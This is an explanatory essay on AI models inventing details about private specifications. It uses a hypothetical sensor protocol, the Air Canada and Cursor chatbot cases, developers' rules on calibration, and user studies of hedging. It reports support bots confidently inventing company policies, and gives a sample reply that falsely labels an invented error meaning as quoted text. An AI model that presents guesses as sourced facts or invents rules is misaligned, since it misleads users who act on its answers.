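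The wording of the prompt probably matters. A phrase such as "for our internal docs" may do little, because it describes what the user wants to write and the model must still infer that the subject is missing from its training data. Adding "assume you have not seen it" makes that inference unnecessary.

The technician might add what they do know, such as that the protocol runs over MQTT. This would rule out some guesses and improve others, since a port common among MQTT systems would then be a sensible one to try first. If the assistant can search the web, it would also help to say that any pages about protocols with similar names describe different systems.

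Telling the model that a protocol is private can make its answer less useful if the technician is wrong. Orrinfeld's protocol might be a public standard that a supplier sold under another name, in which case the model may know the error codes but withhold them or mark them as guesses. A technician who isn't sure should write, "I believe this is private, but tell me if it matches a public protocol." This can lead to some false matches, so the model should name the details that match.

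### A prompt for Orrinfeld's technician

The technician has one line from a log, wants three details, and may share both the line and the protocol's name with the chatbot. The prompt could read:

> Our company, Orrinfeld, wrote the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol for the temperature sensors in our warehouses. We have never published it, so assume you have not seen the specification. All I have is this line from a log: "Sensor 14 connected on port 8883. Server replied: error 7." Do you know which port the protocol uses, how a sensor logs in, and what error 7 means? First tell me in one sentence what information you have. Then label each detail TEXT if it is in the log line, and quote the words; CONVENTION if similar systems usually work that way, and name one; or GUESS for anything else. "I don't know" is a good answer to any part. For anything the log line doesn't answer, tell me which document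 or team to ask.

A poor reply might follow the format and still mislead: "I don't have the specification, so please verify these details. TEXT: The port is 8883. CONVENTION: Sensors log in with an Authorization header. TEXT: Error 7 means that the sensor's key has expired." The log line contains "error 7" but no explanation of it, so the last TEXT label is false. The reply quotes nothing, which should make the technician suspicious, and its opening warning applies equally to the port and the invented meaning.

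A good reply might be: "I have your log line and general knowledge of similar systems, but not the specification. TEXT: Sensor 14 used port 8883 ('connected on port 8883'). I can't tell whether every sensor does. CONVENTION: Many web services take login details in an Authorization header, but yours may not. I don't know what error 7 means. You should be able to find the login method and the meaning of the error code in the specification, or get them from the team that runs the server." The header is X-Sensor-Key, so the convention is wrong here, but the technician knows to look it up before writing any code.

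The parts of this prompt differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them.

| Part of the prompt | Basis |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" is a good answer | Trials of a broader caution on invented medical details; the cost in correct answers is unknown |
| The log line | Experiments with supplied documents, which help but don't stop all guessing |
| A question in place of a task | A comparison of phrasings across different requests |
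| What information the model has, before the details | Reasoning from differences between separate questions |
| A label on each detail | Reasoning, with a warning from the results on refusal codes |
| The protocol is private and unseen | Reasoning |
| No numerical threshold | Tests in which stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy |

The technician can measure some of the harm these instructions do by asking the chatbot ten questions about MQTT, with and without the request for labels and the permission to say "I don't know". They would leave out the statement that the protocol is private, because MQTT is public. If the chatbot answers nine questions correctly without the extra instructions and six with them, the technician may prefer to use the instructions only for private protocols.

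Asking each question more than once is useful because a prompt that produces one well-labelled reply about error 7 may produce a confident invention the next time. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, in Market Business News, covers a 2026 trial of safety reminders in which models gave the same category of response throughout only 80.4% of matched groups of ten runs. That trial measured obedience to unsafe instructions, not invented detail.

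## Deployed assistants: recorded cases, makers' rules and readers' reactions

Most people who ask an assistant about an organisation's rules type their question into a help page or an email without writing a careful prompt. The organisation decides what instructions and documents the assistant receives and what warnings appear with the answer. Two well-known cases show what can happen when the answer is wrong and the reader acts on it.

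### Two wrong answers about company rules

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver at the reduced bereavement rate. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could still claim the rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the actual rule, which excluded requests made after travel. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes the dispute that followed.

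Moffatt phoned the airline the same day, and a representative said each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate, but there was no evidence that the representative had explained when to apply for it. Moffatt then paid more than $1,600 for two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page.

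The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on its website. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

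The case is weaker evidence about language models than about readers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the reply could have come from a badly written or outdated script. But the case shows a careful person relying on a specific, confident answer when the correct rule was one click away. The decision does not record whether Moffatt followed the link.

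The case of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, is closer to that of a private protocol. In April 2025, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam". According to Fortune, the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

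Sam was a bot, and no such policy existed. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Fortune reported a wave of cancellations. Anysphere later said the information was incorrect and, according to CX Network, attributed it to a hallucination.

The customer had described a fault that a policy would have explained. Software subscriptions often limit the number of devices, so the invented rule sounded plausible for the same reason that port 8883 does for Orrinfeld's sensors. It was also harder to check than Air Canada's, because companies rarely state which policies they do not have. A customer who searched the website and found nothing could have concluded that the policy was too new to appear there, and only Anysphere could confirm whether it existed.

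Neither case shows how often assistants invent rules. Measuring that would require knowing how many replies each chatbot sent and checking a random sample of them. If Sam had answered 10,000 emails, the headlines could have been the same whether it invented one policy or 500. Some errors are also more likely to become public than others. Moffatt lost money and kept a screenshot, and Cursor's customers were already discussing the logouts with each other. But a technician who tries a guessed port leaves no public record if it happens to work, or if it fails and they try another.

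### What the makers ask of their models

Companies often build assistants on another developer's model, and some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when a question goes beyond what they know, especially about details that could affect a user's decisions. It also ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

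This ranking differs from the right-or-wrong grading on most benchmarks, where declining to answer scores no better than a confident error. The ranking clearly counts against confidently inventing Orrinfeld's error codes. But it leaves open whether the model should offer port 8883 as a guess or omit it, because a hedged guess can turn out better or worse than no answer.

Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 1 point, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −0.5. If the model is 40% sure of the port, a hedged guess is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points on average, slightly more than no answer. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −1 instead, the average is −0.2, and the model should leave the port out. Both sets of values fit the ranking. A technician who can test a port in a few seconds would probably prefer the guess, but a nurse asking about an infusion rate should not get one.

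Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The mention of a lack of knowledge is useful for private protocols because a model can acknowledge not knowing the specification even when its answer never varies, as with Orrinfeld's login header.

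Both companies also have rules against misleading people, but their rules on uncertainty fit this problem better because they apply whether or not there is any intent to deceive. The rules against misleading people are about deliberate deception. OpenAI's covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and Anthropic's covers false impressions created by false statements, framing or selective emphasis. The technician would certainly read the reply differently knowing that the model had never seen the specification, but a model can fail to flag a guess without meaning to deceive.

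OpenAI tells its models to avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers, and Anthropic lists unnecessary warnings among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Adding "please verify" to every sentence about MQTT, a thoroughly documented protocol, would go against both companies' guidance.

Published rules describe how a developer wants its models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. Claude Fable 5.1's high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that training a model to acknowledge ignorance is harder than writing a rule about it, although that test gives no credit for flagging a guess.

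Anthropic lets companies that deploy Claude give it another name and personality, as long as Claude does not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Such a rule would have done little for Cursor's customer, who had no obvious reason to ask whether Sam was human. Labeling the email as written by a bot would at least have given the customer a reason to question the policy.

### How readers judge a confident answer

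Readers can doubt an answer without checking it, and still use it. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates scepticism (recognising that a reply may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision), and notes that research often confuses the three. Orrinfeld's technician could suspect that port 8883 is a guess, have no time to look it up, and type it into the server anyway.

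Readers tend to trust a model's answer too much when it gives no sign of doubt. In experiments, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). Readers may therefore trust a full page about Orrinfeld's protocol, with fields, codes and a troubleshooting section, more than a single guessed port number, although the page contains more guesses.

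Fluent wording can have a similar effect. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Good style apparently made up for the errors. A high rating does not necessarily mean that users would act on a system's answers.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested conversational style more directly, in a study described by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They built a health assistant that gave false information, including the claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help* gives the number of participants as 477. Some used a version that made small talk, remembered details and typed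 its replies out gradually, while others got instant, impersonal replies. People who used the chattier version trusted its answers more, even when those answers were false.

Liao and Sundar explain this by saying that people normally assume machines are rigid and lack judgement, and that conversation weakens this assumption. If they are right, a support bot with a human name and a friendly manner removes a useful source of doubt before the customer has read the answer.

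Wrong advice can also make people surer of themselves. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes a 2026 preprint by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, with five experiments and 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts. When participants saw the AI's mostly wrong advice, they gave a third as many right answers as without it, yet were more than twice as confident. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and a confident suggestion can easily sway people about a film they only half remember. But a technician who has never seen the specification has even less knowledge to check the model's answer against.

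### What changes when the answer expresses doubt

An early experiment suggests that people may rely less on a model when it expresses doubt in the first person. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

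This result suggests that "I haven't seen Orrinfeld's specification" would work better than "Port numbers may vary between systems", although the experiment did not compare those sentences. The first also gives the technician information about where this answer came from, while the second would be true of almost any answer about ports.

When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of a model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The benefit depends on that confidence being informative, which it is not when the model repeats the same wrong header every time.

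People react differently to doubt in a chatbot's replies. Aalborg University describes a small study with 24 participants in which confident replies seemed more credible, and participants more often chose the chatbot as their main source after reading them. Some lost trust when the chatbot sounded too confident, especially if it could not support its answer. Others found "I'm not sure" honest, and some preferred neutral language. A company that wants its assistant to seem competent therefore has a commercial reason to remove hedges, even though some customers would welcome them.

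In the largest of these experiments, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 people right and wrong chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Each answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, another kind of confidence or source indicator, or no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was correct and rated it again. Confidence and source indicators slightly changed the first ratings but not the second. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

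A flag may still be useful even though the effect disappeared, because it has to work before the reader knows the truth, when the technician is deciding whether to try the port. A more serious limit is that the experiment measured opinions, and a small change in a trust rating may not change whether anyone looks up the port.

The result does suggest that flags don't protect trust when an answer turns out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, and several expected a low-confidence label to soften their disappointment. One said, "at least I understood that it was low confidence and it was incorrect." But in the experiment, the label had no measurable effect on trust once people knew about the error.

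The people interviewed also understood "confidence" in very different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not have to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A technician who saw "85% confident" beside a list of Orrinfeld's message fields could therefore think the specification supported most of the list, even though the model never had the specification.

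### A notice under the box or a flag on the claim

Most chat products permanently display a notice, usually near the text box, that the assistant can make mistakes. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that such warnings are everywhere and that users often accept wrong answers anyway. They also cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. So a general notice can make people more careful, but it cannot show them which answers need checking.

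The table compares several ways to disclose a guess, using invented wording. The technician has pasted in the log line about port 8883 and error 7.

| Form | Wording | What the technician can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent notice | "This assistant can make mistakes." | Nothing about this reply |
| Score for the reply | "Confidence: 85%" | Unclear, since readers interpret the number differently |
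| Opening sentence | "I have your log line, but I haven't seen the specification." | What the model had to work with, but not which details it guessed |
| Flag on the claim | "Error 7 may mean a failed login. That is a guess; check the specification's list of error codes." | Which detail is a guess and where to check it |

Flagging the claim itself also helps when somebody copies part of the reply. If the technician pastes a block of settings into a file, a comment on the same line as the port number, such as "guessed port, not confirmed", is copied too, but a notice under the chat box or a caveat in the opening sentence is not. This matters because the next person to edit the file may never see the conversation.

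More detailed signs of uncertainty do not always make readers more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions using prepared replies from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the replies were wrong. Participants could also search the web or follow links supplied with the replies. One group saw no signs of uncertainty, and the other groups saw signs with different levels of detail.

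| Where the uncertainty appeared | How it looked | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | A bar with one score | Less confidence in their own answers; no rise in agreement with the model |
| Each reasoning step | A diagram of linked claims with scores | The same, and fewer searches and link checks |
| Each word | Red shading, darker for less certain words | More agreement with the model |

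None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. Shading individual words, the most detailed display, led people to agree with the model more often. Scores for reasoning steps led them to check less themselves, perhaps because examining the diagram felt like checking.

This is a problem for the idea that more specific flags are better. One possible explanation is that readers treat unmarked words as approved. If the model shades "8883" dark red and leaves "Authorization" pale, the technician may take the pale word as confirmed, although both are guesses and the pale one is wrong. Such shading shows how probable each word was when the model wrote it, not whether the model had a source.

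The result may not apply to every specific flag. The displays differed in form as well as detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of marking single words from the effect of red shading. The groups were small, at about 48 people each, and no display told readers where a claim came from. Readers also had to work out what a shade of red on a single word meant, which they would not have to do with a plain statement about one fact, such as "This code is a guess."

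Other studies that Warren and colleagues review found both benefits and drawbacks. In one, highlighting the uncertain parts of a reply reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. In another, highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit helped them finish faster, and they preferred it. The second kind of highlighting seems a good model for Orrinfeld's assistant because it marks where the reader needs to act. In a setup script, those places would be the port, the header name and the meaning of each error code.

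Flags also need to make checking easy. Liao and Sundar gave some participants a way to verify the health assistant's claims. Just seeing the option had almost no effect, but people who used it trusted the chatbot much less afterwards and found its information less credible. Given a free choice, exactly half used it. Similarly, Moffatt's link to the bereavement page could help only a reader who had a reason to click on it. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people often leave such links unopened, and that more people look at the evidence when it appears inside the reply, for example in a drop-down panel.

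When a protocol is private, the assistant usually has no evidence to show, but it can name the document or team that would have it, as Orrinfeld's technician asked in the sample prompt. A flag that reads "check the error-code appendix" leaves the technician less work than one that reads "please verify".

### Whether readers stop noticing hedges

A common worry is that people will stop reading hedges they see too often. This is reasonable for general notices, which appear with every reply whether or not anything is wrong. The experiments above provide little direct evidence on it, because they recorded reactions to a handful of answers. A habit of ignoring flags might take weeks to form, and researchers would have to follow people at work to see it.

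The answer probably depends on which details an assistant hedges. Suppose a company's assistant gives its technicians 100 details a week, and 20 of them are wrong.

| Hedging policy | Details hedged | Errors among them | Chance that checking a hedged detail finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge everything | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Hedge selectively | 25 | 16 | 64% |

When the assistant hedges everything, a technician who checks hedged details does no better than one who picks details at random, and could sensibly ignore the hedges. With selective hedging, the technician would catch 16 of the 20 errors in 25 checks. That is almost two errors for every three checks, which is a good reason to keep reading the hedges.

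The other four errors are among the 75 unhedged details. That is only about 5%, but the technician is now less likely to look for them. The shaded words point to the same danger, which grows as the flags become more reliable, because people have more reason to trust a detail without one. Selective hedging therefore works only as well as the model chooses which details to hedge, and it chooses poorly for conventions that it repeats the same way every time.

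So far, Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that a well-phrased hedge can change what people do, while Warren and colleagues give a reason to expect a modest effect. The results of Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that not every finer-grained signal will help. All three studies used questions with public answers, and none told readers that the model had never had access to the document in question. That message is simpler than a degree of confidence and probably easier to act on, but its effect on readers still needs to be tested.

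When a technician asks about an unseen protocol without pasting anything in, every specific detail in the reply is a guess. One clear sentence at the top then works as well as flagging each detail: "I haven't seen this specification, so everything below is a guess based on similar systems." Its wording is as general as that of the permanent notice, but it refers to the reply the technician is about to use rather than to all of the assistant's replies. If the reply includes settings to copy, the assistant should repeat the warning inside them, next to the port.
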